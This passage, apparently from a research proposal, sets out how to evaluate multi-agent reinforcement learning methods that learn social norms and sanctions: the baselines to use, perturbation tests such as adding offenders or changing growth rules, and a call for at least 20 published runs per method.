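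The baselines should include agents with no norm, agents with a norm-free motive such as inequality aversion, and the best fixed rule that a person can write. To measure the effect of learning both levels together, researchers could train new agents from the start under the norm that a method eventually learned. If the new agents did much better than the original ones, learning both levels together hurt performance. If they did worse, the norm's gradual development may have helped, as early practice at punishing did in the foraging game.

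After training, the researchers should disturb each group. They could add an offender or a newcomer that has to learn the norm, or replace some members with agents that have no motive to punish. They could also stop any outside payments, or change the growth rules so that another colour becomes better for everyone. A group that relies on a convention might keep to it despite the offender, but fail to switch colours when the growth rules change. A regulator might adapt quickly to the new rules but lose control of the group once its fines stop.

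The comparison would need at least 20 runs per method, with each run's result published, because Vinitsky and colleagues' runs varied so widely that an average could hide opposite outcomes. Training should also continue well past the first success, because the version with an unfrozen classifier would have looked successful if they had stopped early.
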